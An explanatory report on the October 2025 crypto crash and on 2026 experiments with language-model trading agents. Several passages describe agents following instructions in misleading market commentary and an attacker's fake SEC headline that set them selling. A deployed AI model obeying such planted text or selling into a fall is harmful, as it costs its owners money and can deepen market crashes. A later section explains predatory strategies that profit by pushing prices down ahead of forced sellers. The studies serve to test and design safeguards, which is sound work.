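The times below for the low and for Binance's faults come from the exchange itself.

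| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Trump announces the 100% tariff and the steep fall begins |
| 21:15 | Exchanges close $3.2bn of positions in one minute, by Amberdata's count |
| 21:18 | Transfers between customers' accounts slow down at Binance |
| 21:19 | Forced selling peaks on Hyperliquid |
| 21:20–21:21 | Prices reach their low |
| 21:36 | Severe mispricing of some collateral begins at Binance |
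| 21:51 | Binance's transfers return to normal |
| 22:15 | Binance's collateral mispricing ends |

Over the 14 hours that Amberdata studied, bitcoin fell as much as 14.9% but finished down 6.8%. Aave, a smaller coin, fell as much as 69% and finished down 16%. A tariff might justify a lower price for risky assets, but it hardly explains why Aave lost two thirds of its value and regained most of it the same night.

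On Binance, the Cosmos token briefly fell from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent. Sellers had used up the recent buy orders and reached ones that customers had placed years earlier, some in 2019, and never cancelled. These old orders worked much like the one-cent placeholder quotes of May 2010. White points out that crypto also had no market-wide trading pause to give buyers time to return.

### Counting the liquidations

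The $19bn figure comes from the data company CoinGlass. Amberdata counted $9.89bn in liquidations, including $6.93bn between 20:50 and 21:30. Both totals are probably too low, because Binance's public feed reports at most one liquidation per second for each contract. If Binance closes 500 positions in the same bitcoin contract in one second, 499 do not appear. CoinGlass says OKX, another large exchange, also limits what it reports.

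This distorts comparisons between exchanges. *How a Harvard grad helped make Hyperliquid the biggest new player* (Weiss and Schwartz, 2026) quotes CoinGlass figures of more than $10bn in liquidations on Hyperliquid, $4.6bn on Bybit and $2.4bn on Binance. Hyperliquid may lead partly because it reports all its liquidations. The totals also count the full size of each position, which is more than traders lost. The trader in the example above would add $10,000 to the total after losing $1,000.

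### The case against Binance

Binance accepted several unusual tokens as collateral, including USDe, which its issuer, Ethena, designed to be worth a dollar. Capozzalo and Omelchenko (2025) report in *Is Binance to Blame?* that Binance valued these tokens at the prices on its own exchange and ignored larger markets elsewhere. USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance but barely moved on Curve, another trading platform.

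Suppose a trader has put up 10,000 USDe and must keep at least $7,000 of collateral. Binance values the tokens at only $6,500, so it closes the position even if the trader's bet has lost no money. Anyone selling 10,000 USDe on Curve could still get close to $10,000.

Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investor Dragonfly, accused Binance of liquidating positions it should have left alone. By rough estimates, sales of $60m to $90m of USDe led to between $500m and $1bn of forced liquidations on Binance. Some commentators thought the panic spread from there to other exchanges. The pricing program apparently ran as written, but it relied on a market too thin to give a sensible price. This was a component fault in the second sense, because the program did not serve its owner well.

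Binance apologised and paid about $283m to users who had held USDe and two similar tokens as collateral. It also changed how it prices these tokens, as The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reported. Two days later it promised another $300m to customers who had suffered forced liquidations and $100m in cheap loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

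### What the timing rules out

Binance acknowledged making errors but denied that they caused the crash. It said in a statement, reproduced in Deep News' *Binance* (2025), that prices reached their low between 21:20 and 21:21, while the severe fall in the collateral tokens came after 21:36. In a later review, it said that about 75% of the day's liquidations had happened before its collateral prices went wrong.

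These are Binance's own records, and it has an obvious interest in what they show, but other data support the same order of events. The busiest minute for liquidations was 21:15 in Amberdata's figures and 21:19 in Hyperliquid's records, both well before 21:36. The severe mispricing therefore cannot have caused the fall to the low. It also fails the replacement test, because the market would still have crashed if Binance had priced the tokens correctly. The mispricing did cause losses for customers whose collateral was sound and whose positions Binance closed afterwards.

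The timing doesn't rule out a role for the mispricing. Binance's statement refers only to the "severe" fall in the tokens, so a smaller discount could have forced some sales earlier. The mispricing may also have slowed the recovery, since about a quarter of the day's liquidations came after the severe fall began.

Binance's other fault, a database problem that slowed transfers between customers' accounts, began at 21:18, before the low. Some customers could not add collateral in time to save their positions. Qureshi said that market makers were also unable to move their holdings because Binance's connections were failing, although Binance maintains that its trading connections worked normally. The database problem may have deepened the last two or three minutes of the fall, but prices had already been dropping for almost half an hour when it began.

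The dispute over the cause continued in January 2026, when Star Xu, the head of OKX, blamed the crash on "irresponsible marketing campaigns by certain companies", which CoinGecko treats as an accusation against Binance. Bloomberg Law's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reported that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called claims that the exchange was responsible "far-fetched". If promotions did encourage too much borrowing, the problem would resemble the quant funds' leverage in 2007 more than a broken program.

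### Measuring the feedback ratio

If a runaway chain of forced sales had driven the crash, the feedback ratio, b, should have reached 1 or more. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, estimated it from Hyperliquid's records. As in the simple formula for b, the method multiplies the price impact of forced selling by the amount of forced selling that came with each 1% fall. For the half-hour from 20:50 this gives:

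b = (0.33% per $100m) × ($58.7m per 1%) ≈ 0.2

At that level, each dollar of selling leads to only about $1.24 in total. The same calculation for other periods gives the following results.

| Period (UTC) | Price fall per $100m of forced selling | Forced selling per 1% fall | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 1.0% | $3.1m | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | 1.0% | $9.8m | 0.10 |
| 20:50–21:20 | 0.33% | $58.7m | 0.20 |
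| 21:20–22:10 | 2.1% | $6.8m | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | 24% | $0.13m | 0.03 |

Forced selling was heavy during the steepest part of the fall, but each sale moved the price relatively little. Later, each sale moved the price much further, but by then the exchange had already closed most of the vulnerable positions. Because the volume of forced selling and the price impact of each sale were never high at the same time, b stayed far below 1.

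Garcia Seuma checked the result in a second way. Forced sales worth $644m reached Hyperliquid's order book in the first half-hour, out of $733m over nearly 16 hours. Treating the first figure as the original burst and the rest as the reaction gives

b = 1 − 644 ÷ 733 ≈ 0.12

This method's figure is probably too low. Liquidation programs act within seconds, so half an hour allows many rounds of selling, and some of the $644m must have been a response to earlier forced sales. The first method does not depend on that split. A third estimate, based on how forced sales cluster in time, fell as the crash began, but it should have risen if a chain reaction was approaching the runaway point.

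The value of b stayed low in large part because Hyperliquid's vault took more than 63% of the forced selling after 20:50 without sending it to the order book. In the worst minute, 21:19, the exchange had $641m of positions to sell and the vault absorbed $576m. If all the forced selling had reached the order book and each dollar had still moved the price by the same amount, b would have been roughly 0.5, and total selling would have been about twice the first sale.

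Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a vault have higher ratios. Public data cannot settle this for Binance because the exchange no longer releases detailed intraday liquidation records, as Garcia Seuma notes in a companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

The formula predicts that forced selling, once it starts, will grow more when b was higher beforehand. Garcia Seuma found no such relationship in 157 cases, although the test had a 96% chance of detecting one as strong as the formula implies. Estimates of b made in advance therefore did not predict how bad a crash would be.

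### What the ratio leaves out

Garcia Seuma's price movements for the half-hour from 20:50 add up to a fall of about 11%. At a fall of a third of a per cent per $100m of forced sales, the $644m sold accounts for only about two percentage points of that. The other nine must have had other causes, such as traders selling on the tariff news, market makers withdrawing their offers, or falling prices on other exchanges.

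There is strong evidence that liquidity disappeared. The quoted cost of trading a given amount in Hyperliquid's six main contracts rose to between three and nine times its usual level on average. Amberdata found that buy orders within 0.5% of bitcoin's price across seven exchanges fell from a total of $53.6m to $170,000 at 21:27. According to *Binance pins crypto’s worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure*, an article on Binance's review of the crash, automatic risk controls led market makers to reduce their exposure. Each firm had good reason to do so, as firms did in the Treasury market in 2014.

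The feedback ratio, b, cannot measure this withdrawal, because it includes the effect of thinner order books on forced sales but not on other sales. An ordinary holder who sold $1m of bitcoin in panic at 21:25 would have pushed the price down much further than at noon, but b excludes that effect. Price impact was about six times as high between 21:20 and 22:10 as in the half-hour before, while b was lower.

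The ratio also covers only one exchange. If three exchanges trade the same coin at the same price, and $100 of selling on any of them triggers $20 of forced sales on each, records from one exchange would give a b of 0.2, but b for the whole market would be 0.6. Garcia Seuma accepts that a low ratio on Hyperliquid does not rule out a stronger chain of forced sales across exchanges.

The links between exchanges worked badly that evening. Fees on the Ethereum network jumped and transfers slowed, so arbitrageurs struggled to move money to wherever prices were lowest. This may have kept buyers away from the worst-hit exchanges, but it may also have slowed the spread of selling, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

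The estimate appears to cover only bitcoin contracts, since its prices run from about $100,700 to $122,700. Bitcoin fell less than the other major coins. Coins with thinner order books could have had a much higher b. Many traders also used one pool of collateral for positions in several coins, so a loss on one could force a sale of another.

On this evidence, the crash began with real news but was mainly an interaction effect. Most likely, many people sold at once while market makers protected themselves, and forced sales made the fall worse. A runaway chain of forced sales within Hyperliquid's bitcoin market is unlikely.

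### The dispute over auto-deleveraging

Hyperliquid closed $2.1bn of positions through auto-deleveraging in 12 minutes. Its rule ranks profitable traders by their percentage profit multiplied by their leverage, then closes positions from the highest score down until it has closed enough. The rule derives from one that the exchange BitMEX introduced in 2016, and exchanges that handle over 95% of perpetual futures trading use some version of it.

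Jeff Yan, Hyperliquid's co-founder, was satisfied that the platform had worked as intended. Chitra, who runs the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, argued that the rule closed far more than it needed to. Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report* describes the public row that followed, in which Chitra put the size of the positions closed unnecessarily at more than $650m. Chitra's estimate of the profit traders lost as a result is much smaller, between $45.0m and $51.7m.

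Yan replied that auto-deleveraging had made users hundreds of millions of dollars by closing their short positions at favourable prices. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate analysis of Hyperliquid's records that supports him. The exchange closed many short positions near the low, and their owners would have lost money by holding them through the rebound. But this was luck, because if prices had kept falling, the same closures would have cost those traders large profits. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that the rule was well designed.

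Campbell and colleagues object that the rule gives too little weight to which accounts could fail next. Suppose an exchange must close $300,000 of short positions and has two candidates.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Short position | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Collateral, including profits | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Leverage | 4 | 8 |
| Profit | 15% | 5% |
| Score under the usual rule | 0.6 | 0.4 |
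| Position left under the usual rule | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Position left under Campbell and colleagues' rule | $333,000 | $167,000 |

The usual rule takes the whole reduction from A, which has the higher score, and leaves B with a position eight times its collateral. A rebound of more than 12.5% would then bankrupt B and create a new gap. Campbell and colleagues would cut the most leveraged account first and continue until both have the same leverage, about 3.3. Neither account would then fail unless the price rose by 30%. They applied a more elaborate version to Hyperliquid's data and found that the exchange's expected loss was lower than under its actual closures.

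They concede that traders who have just made large profits may pose little risk to the exchange. They also note that Chitra's model takes money from winners, while real exchanges close the winners' positions, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Closing a position at a fair price costs its owner nothing at that moment.

Chitra's central result is that no rule can fully satisfy three aims at once: keeping the exchange solvent, treating traders fairly and protecting the exchange's future income. Hyperliquid stayed solvent, but at the end of November the total value of its open positions was still nearly 50% below its earlier level, while Binance's had recovered. Some traders blamed auto-deleveraging for the difference. Blockworks quoted a complaint that even a trader with 1.2x leverage could have lost an entire position.

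Auto-deleveraging may also have driven away some of the buyers the market needed. Cryptonewz (2026) explains that market makers typically own coins and hold an equal short position in perpetual futures, so a price move in either direction costs them nothing. If an exchange closes the short position, the market maker is left with coins that are losing value, and the safe response is to sell them or at least stop offering to buy more. Campbell and colleagues' method for accounts with several positions would cut hedged positions less, but an exchange can allow only for the hedges it can see, and a market maker may keep its coins elsewhere.

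## Experiments with language-model traders: does capability calm a market?

In October 2025, crypto exchanges' liquidation rules and market makers' risk controls worked the same way regardless of why prices had fallen. A trader that could recognise a temporary panic might keep its assets, or buy more, instead of selling with everyone else. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read news and reason about prices. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested what happens when many of them trade together.

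### How alike the models trade

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked whether more capable models also trade more alike. One of the researchers, Andrew Lo, had also studied the quant funds' losses of 2007. The study splits each order into two parts:

order = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The first part pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and λ measures how strongly the trader responds to the gap between price and value. Suppose an asset is worth $120 and trades at $100. A model that typically buys 1.5 shares per dollar of the gap (λ = 1.5) would buy 30. If it buys only 24, the remainder is −6. The remainder reflects everything else that influenced the order, such as a recent price trend or an analyst's opinion. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since a trader may have good reason to consider those things.

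If the traders' remainders are unrelated, they mostly cancel out in a large market. To see what happens when they are related, suppose that each of N traders has a remainder with variance σ², a measure of how widely it varies, and that any two remainders have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

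variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

As more traders join, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same, so the total never falls below ρσ².

Ross and colleagues estimated that the variance σ² was 0.021 for a single model and that the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation ρ of about 0.48. With 100 traders this similar, the variance would be 0.0101, about fifty times the 0.0002 expected from 100 independent traders. Even an unlimited number of them would cancel out one another's remainders only about as well as two independent traders.

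To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios with different gaps, trends, volatility and analyst views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher general capability had more strongly correlated remainders. This held whether they measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, or by ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers. After adjusting for capability, two models from the same company were not significantly more alike, so buying models from several companies might not add much variety.

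The finding comes from only a few models. Each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The two capability measures also rank some models differently. Among the eight models in the paper's appendix, GPT-5.4 nano is second from bottom on the exam but third from top in the chatbot ratings. Weaker models may give more erratic answers, which would lower their measured correlation even if their underlying tendencies were as similar as those of stronger models. Averaging five answers reduces this problem but does not remove it.

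A higher correlation doesn't necessarily raise the floor either, because the floor also depends on σ². Suppose weak models have a σ² of 0.040 and a ρ of 0.2, while strong ones have a σ² of 0.015 and a ρ of 0.5. The floor is 0.0080 for the weak models and 0.0075 for the strong ones, so the strong models are more alike but slightly less disruptive. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that better reasoning could reduce σ², but their regressions show how capability affects the correlation, which is only one of the two factors that determine the floor.

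### More AI traders, with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. AI agents, which are language models that act on their own, traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The agents saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

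The price moved closer to the true value as AI agents replaced more of the noise traders. When all the traders were AI agents, the remaining error depended on how strongly they responded to a difference between the price and the true value.

| Model | Shares bought per dollar of gap (λ) | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
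| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

Sonnet is the most capable of the three models on both general measures, but it left the largest pricing error because it placed the most cautious orders. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but greater capability did not guarantee a more accurate price here. The comparison with noise traders is also a weak test, because they ignore the asset's value, while real markets already have investors who buy when a price looks too low.

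In a second experiment, every agent also read eight market comments each round. When the comments were vague and pointed in different directions, the agents still kept the price closer to its true value than noise traders did. But when all eight comments claimed the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high, the pricing error grew with the agents' share of the market. With only AI agents trading, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of noise traders.

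The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. The experiment therefore partly measures how readily models follow instructions in text they read, a known weakness that developers try to train out. Under the vague commentary, every order pushed the price towards the true value. Under the misleading commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

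Simple arithmetic suggests that the agents did worse than they would have by just believing what they read. A price stuck at $100 would have been wrong by $10 on average, and noise traders are unlikely to do better than that. Agents that fully accepted the commentary but otherwise traded sensibly would have left the price about 20% to 30% too low, an average error of $21 to $31, or two to three times the noise traders' error. The agents' actual error was five to seven times the noise traders', so they probably overshot even the false estimate. If so, poor reasoning made the result worse, and better traders might have stopped sooner.

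The researchers ran each version of the first experiment only five times and each version of the second only three. All the agents also started with the same portfolio, so they tended to run out of cash or shares at similar times. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main reason agents using different model families behaved alike in the simulation. Real customers' portfolios vary much more.

### Agents that sell into a fall

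*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) came closer to simulating a flash crash. Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, and it had to buy, sell or hold. The model always managed 300 shares, but the recent price change, the profit or loss on the shares and the news varied.

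The models reacted very differently to price changes without news. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold 89% of the time when its shares had already lost 3% and the price had just fallen 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if they had lost money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in an asset worth $100. Each simulated agent made a decision every four minutes, buying or selling with the probabilities measured in the first stage, so they did not consult the models again for each trade. When an agent sold, it sold all its shares in one order.

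The other side of the market consisted of value traders, who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price was below $100. To imitate the crash of 2010, a large seller sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733 a second. The price settles where the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells:

fall in price = 733 ÷ 80 ≈ $9.20

This matches the 9.2% fall in the simulation without AI agents. If 400 agents also sell their combined 120,000 shares over four minutes, adding 500 shares a second, the same calculation gives a fall of $15.40. With 400 agents following DeepSeek's policy, the simulated price fell 17.3%. It fell further than calculated partly because liquidity thinned as prices became more volatile. When Wang and Saxena switched off that thinning, the price fell 13.4%, so thinner liquidity accounted for about half of the extra fall the agents caused.

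They also tested a milder shock, in which a seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The table shows the deepest fall, averaged over 50 runs.

| Traders added to the market | Fall after the milder shock | Fall in the crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 6.7% | 17.3% |

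The DeepSeek agents could cause a crash after a shock that the market would otherwise have absorbed. With 300 of them, the milder shock led to a fall of at least 5% in 94% of runs. These figures depend on nine answers from the model for each market situation. When Wang and Saxena repeatedly redrew those answers at random, 400 DeepSeek agents usually deepened the larger crash to between 15.8% and 18.1%. DeepSeek's effect on the larger crash was therefore fairly stable, but Gemini's effect on the milder shock varied enormously.

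The price fell further, by 35.9%, when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, because more of them sold before the value traders had absorbed the earlier sales. Mixing the three models in equal numbers reduced the fall to 12.8%. Part of the improvement came from having fewer DeepSeek agents, since a third of the agents now followed Luna's policy of not selling on price alone.

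An owner's instructions could matter as much as the choice of model. Luna agents did not deepen the crash under the standard prompt. But when Wang and Saxena gave 400 Luna agents five different investing styles, including following the price trend, the crash deepened from 9.2% to 12.7%.

In separate runs, an attacker planted a fake headline about an SEC investigation. The headline led Luna to sell 77% of the time and the other two models to sell every time. When 400 agents followed any one of the models, the price fell by at least 5% in every run.

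### Halting the agents or selling their shares

Wang and Saxena tested two automatic safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement. One stops an agent from trading once its losses reach 3% of a full position. The other freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Either safeguard alone reduced the larger crash with 400 DeepSeek agents to 9.2%, the same as without AI agents. Limit Up-Limit Down, the existing US pause for individual stocks, reduced it only to 12.9%.

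A loss limit that sells the agent's shares has the opposite effect. With stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The feedback ratio explains why. In a calm market, each share sold in the simulation lowers the price by $0.0004. If 400 agents hold 300 shares each and all their stop-losses lie within one dollar of one another, the ratio is

b = $0.0004 per share × 120,000 shares per dollar = 48

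That is far above the runaway point of 1. Selling all 120,000 shares at once would lower the price by $48 even if liquidity did not thin. Freezing the agents' orders did not help, because the stop-losses bypassed the freeze.

Halting could in theory trap investors in a stock whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the true value by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and the agents' owners lost more than investors who held their shares. With both safeguards, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

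These results depend on who stops trading. Both safeguards halted only the AI agents, while the value traders, who knew what the asset was worth and never ran out of money, kept buying. Real buyers are less dependable. In the Treasury market in 2014 and the crypto market in 2025, much of the damage came from market makers who withdrew to protect themselves. If AI agents supplied much of a market's buying, the same safeguards could remove buyers when the market needed them most. The freeze also disrupted ordinary trading, stopping 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour when there was no shock.

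Few published designs include such safeguards. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven academic trading agents and found none that enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. All seven are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker, so a firm that connected one to a real account would need to add its own controls.

### Experiments without a crash

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can trade well under calm conditions. It repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which people who knew only their own price limits soon found a sensible market price. Eleven buyers had maximum prices from $0.75 to $3.25, and eleven sellers had minimum prices over the same range. The ideal outcome is six trades at about $2.00. A buyer willing to pay $3.25 and a seller willing to accept $0.75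 gain $2.50 between them, the next pair gains $2.00, and so on, for a total of $7.50.

Efficiency is the share of that $7.50 the traders obtain. Struski and colleagues ran the experiment ten times for each of three models, with five rounds per run.

| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Typical distance of prices from $2.00, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 11.7% |
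| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 15.6% |
| People in 1962 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

The smallest model produced the most efficient market. GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents usually improved on the best offer by a single cent and did not accept another trader's offer until the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices had almost closed. A round ended after 300 turns, so many agents ran out of time and earned nothing. Each was trying to get a better price, as its instructions required, but together they made fewer than four trades a round on average.

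Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to isolate the effect of model size. GPT-5.4 mini differs from GPT-5.4 in more than size, and a longer round might have narrowed the gap between them. Nobody in this market could resell what they had bought or be forced to sell, so it could not crash as real markets have. The results do show that a more capable trader is not always more willing to trade, and a market maker that always held out for one more cent would supply little liquidity.

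*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied competition for a scarce resource instead of trading. The physicist Neil Johnson also led the 2012 study that counted mini flash crashes. In the 2026 experiment, seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them, like devices trying to use one wireless channel. If too many tried, the system overloaded and those that had held back scored a point.

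The study compared populations of agents at five levels of sophistication, which added differences between models, learning from past results and a tendency to form groups. When the resource could serve more than about half of the agents, the most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. When it could serve fewer, they overloaded it more often than the simplest population did. The reason, which resembles Ross and colleagues' floor, is that swings in demand depend on the sum of the squares of the sizes of the groups that act together. Seven independent agents give 7 × 1² = 7, two groups of three and a single agent give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, and one group of seven gives 7² = 49.

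Liquidity is also a scarce resource when many traders want to sell at once, so the experiment is a useful analogy for a crash. But the experiment had no price, whereas in a real market the price falls until new buyers arrive. The comparison also favoured the simplest agents. Each tried to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the share of agents the resource could serve, so their average demand matched its capacity from the start. The other agents did not know the capacity.

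"Sophistication" in this experiment also has little to do with reasoning ability. The agents used versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by 2026 standards. They only had to predict the next number in a sequence. Johnson reports that much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did worse than smaller ones in the same game. That result is more relevant to capable traders, but the game is still not a test of trading.

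### Applying the replacement test

Wang and Saxena's simulation comes close to running the replacement test directly. Replacing 400 DeepSeek agents with 400 Luna agents removes the extra 8.1 percentage points from the larger crash and leaves the original 9.2% fall. The DeepSeek agents had no bug, but they served their owners badly. They sold 66% of their shares at least 5% below the true value, and their owners finished 6.9% behind an investor who simply held. The extra fall therefore came from a component fault, in the second sense of competence, repeated across hundreds of accounts.

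The agents differed in this respect from the quant funds of 2007 and the market makers of 2014, which had good reasons to protect themselves. But the simulation makes holding look easy, because the price always returns to a fixed true value. A real trader watching a 6% fall doesn't know whether the price will recover. Luna's policy of ignoring price changes would look much worse if a stock were falling for a good reason that wasn't yet public. Luna also did nothing to calm the market, since it bought none of the shares other traders were selling.

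Ross and colleagues' result with misleading commentary also looks like a component fault in the second sense. Agents that gave less weight to the unsupported claims would have valued the asset better and kept the price closer to its true value. This is some evidence that better reasoning would help, but Sonnet, which scored highest on general capability, traded in the wrong direction most often.

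Better traders could also make bad days rarer but more severe. Suppose that each of 400 agents wrongly sells on one day in five, independently of the others. About 80 sell on a typical day, and rarely more than 105. Suppose they are then replaced by better agents that are wrong on only one day in a hundred, but all on the same day. Nobody sells by mistake on the other 99 days, but on that day all 400 sell at once. If the market can absorb sales from 105 agents but not from 400, the better agents cause a crash that the worse ones would not have caused.

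Whether this trade-off is real depends on how often capable models make the same mistake at the same time. The experiments don't measure how often this happens, because the researchers chose when to introduce the shock or the false commentary. They do show that similar behaviour among models can help when the shared information is good and do great harm when it is bad.

None of the experiments tests competence in the third sense, which requires a trader to account for its effect on everyone else. Wang and Saxena's market descriptions did not mention other AI agents, so the models had no information that hundreds of accounts might sell on the same signal. A model with that information might keep its position or try to sell before the others.

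### The models tested and the trading that AI agents do now

None of the four studies tested the strongest public models as of December 2026, which were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The most capable models they tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and many of the others were small, cheap versions. The best current models might therefore recognise a temporary fall or reject misleading commentary. The results are more relevant to the low-cost models that a service might choose for thousands of small accounts.

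AI agents already trade real money, but the known amounts are small. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported the US broker's announcement in May 2026 that customers would be able to let AI agents trade shares from a separate account, which limits how much an agent can spend. According to The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, or about one for every 400 Robinhood customers. Wang and Saxena put the number at over 150,000 by September. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call, puts the accounts' combined assets at more than $250m. Robinhood held nearly $400bn for all its customers, so the agents' accounts held about 0.06% of the total.

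Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports that other brokers popular with small investors, including Webull, Public.com and eToro, offer related services. Large US banks have also begun using AI agents in their trading and treasury departments, according to Almazora (2026) in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. Professional traders interviewed that November were less impressed. They expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. There appears to be no public figure for AI agents' share of all trading.

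The simulated agents also managed much more money than Robinhood's. Each of Wang and Saxena's 400 agents managed $30,000 of shares, while Robinhood's $250m, spread over 150,000 accounts, averages about $1,700 each. Matching the simulation would take about 7,000 average accounts, all fully invested in the same thinly traded stock and following the same model's decisions.

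## Skilled traders who profit from making a fall worse

The AI agents that deepened Wang and Saxena's simulated crash lost money for their owners, so better agents would have helped. But some traders can make money by deepening a fall, and greater skill might make them more harmful. Economists worked out decades ago how this could happen, and recent experiments suggest that learning algorithms can discover such strategies by themselves.

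### Selling ahead of trend followers

Trend followers, also called positive-feedback traders, buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Economists had usually assumed that well-informed speculators would trade against them and so correct their mistakes. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) showed that speculators can instead profit by trading ahead of trend followers. Speculators buy early, which raises the price and leads trend followers to push it up further. The same strategy works when prices fall, with speculators selling early and trend followers pushing the price down further.

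In an invented example, a share trades at $100, and each million shares of net selling lowers the price by $1. On Monday, speculators learn that the share is worth $98, which everyone else will learn on Wednesday. On Tuesday, trend followers will sell half a million shares for every $1 the price fell on Monday.

| Step | Shares | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: speculators sell short | 4m | $96 |
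| Tuesday: trend followers sell | 2m | $94 |
| Tuesday: speculators buy back | 4m | $98 |

The speculators sell at an average of $98, buy back at an average of $96 and make $8m. If they had sold only 2m shares, Monday's price would have stopped at the correct $98 and they would have made $2m. They therefore have a reason to push the price below what they know the share is worth. The trend followers sell at an average of $95 and are $6m worse off than if they had kept their shares.

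Without trend followers, the speculators would gain nothing from the extra selling. They would sell 4m shares at an average of $98 and buy them back at $98 once the news was public.

The speculators deepen the fall in this example by making the first sale bigger. This is why, as De Long and colleagues concluded, adding more forward-looking speculators can make prices swing further from their true value. There is no runaway chain of selling here, because the feedback ratio is only 0.5 and the trend followers react once.

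### Selling ahead of a forced seller

Brunnermeier and Pedersen described a related strategy in *Predatory Trading* (2005). Its victim is a trader who has to sell, perhaps because a lender wants its money back. Rivals who know this sell first and buy back after the forced sale has pushed the price down.

Suppose a fund must sell 5m shares in the same market, starting from $100. If nobody interferes, its sales take the price to $95 and it receives an average of $97.50. If a rival sells 3m shares first, the price falls to $97, and the fund's sales then take it to $92. The rival buys its shares back as the price rises to $95. It has sold at an average of $98.50 and bought at an average of $93.50, a gain of $15m. The fund receives $15m less than it would have without the rival, and the price falls $3 further before recovering to $95.

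A rival can also cause the forced sale. If the fund's lender will close the position at $98, the fund is safe while the price is $100, but the rival can sell enough to push the price below $98. Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that a trader can profit from triggering another trader's crisis this way, and that the crisis can spread to other traders and markets.

A trader using this strategy needs to know who might have to sell and at what price, which outsiders usually cannot see. The quant funds of 2007 could probably guess one another's positions, but Khandani and Lo's indirect evidence cannot show whether a fund sold to protect itself or to profit.

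### Algorithms that learn to create bubbles

The strategies above come from economists' models of rational traders. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used simulations to test whether algorithms would find similar strategies by trial and error. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises the simulations.

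The algorithms use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much it expects each action to earn in each situation. Suppose the table values selling after a price rise at 10, and the latest attempt turns out to be worth 20. If the program gives new experience a weight of 0.1, the entry becomes

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11

The program, which is given no trading strategy, usually chooses the action with the highest value. It sometimes tries another, but does so less often as it gains experience.

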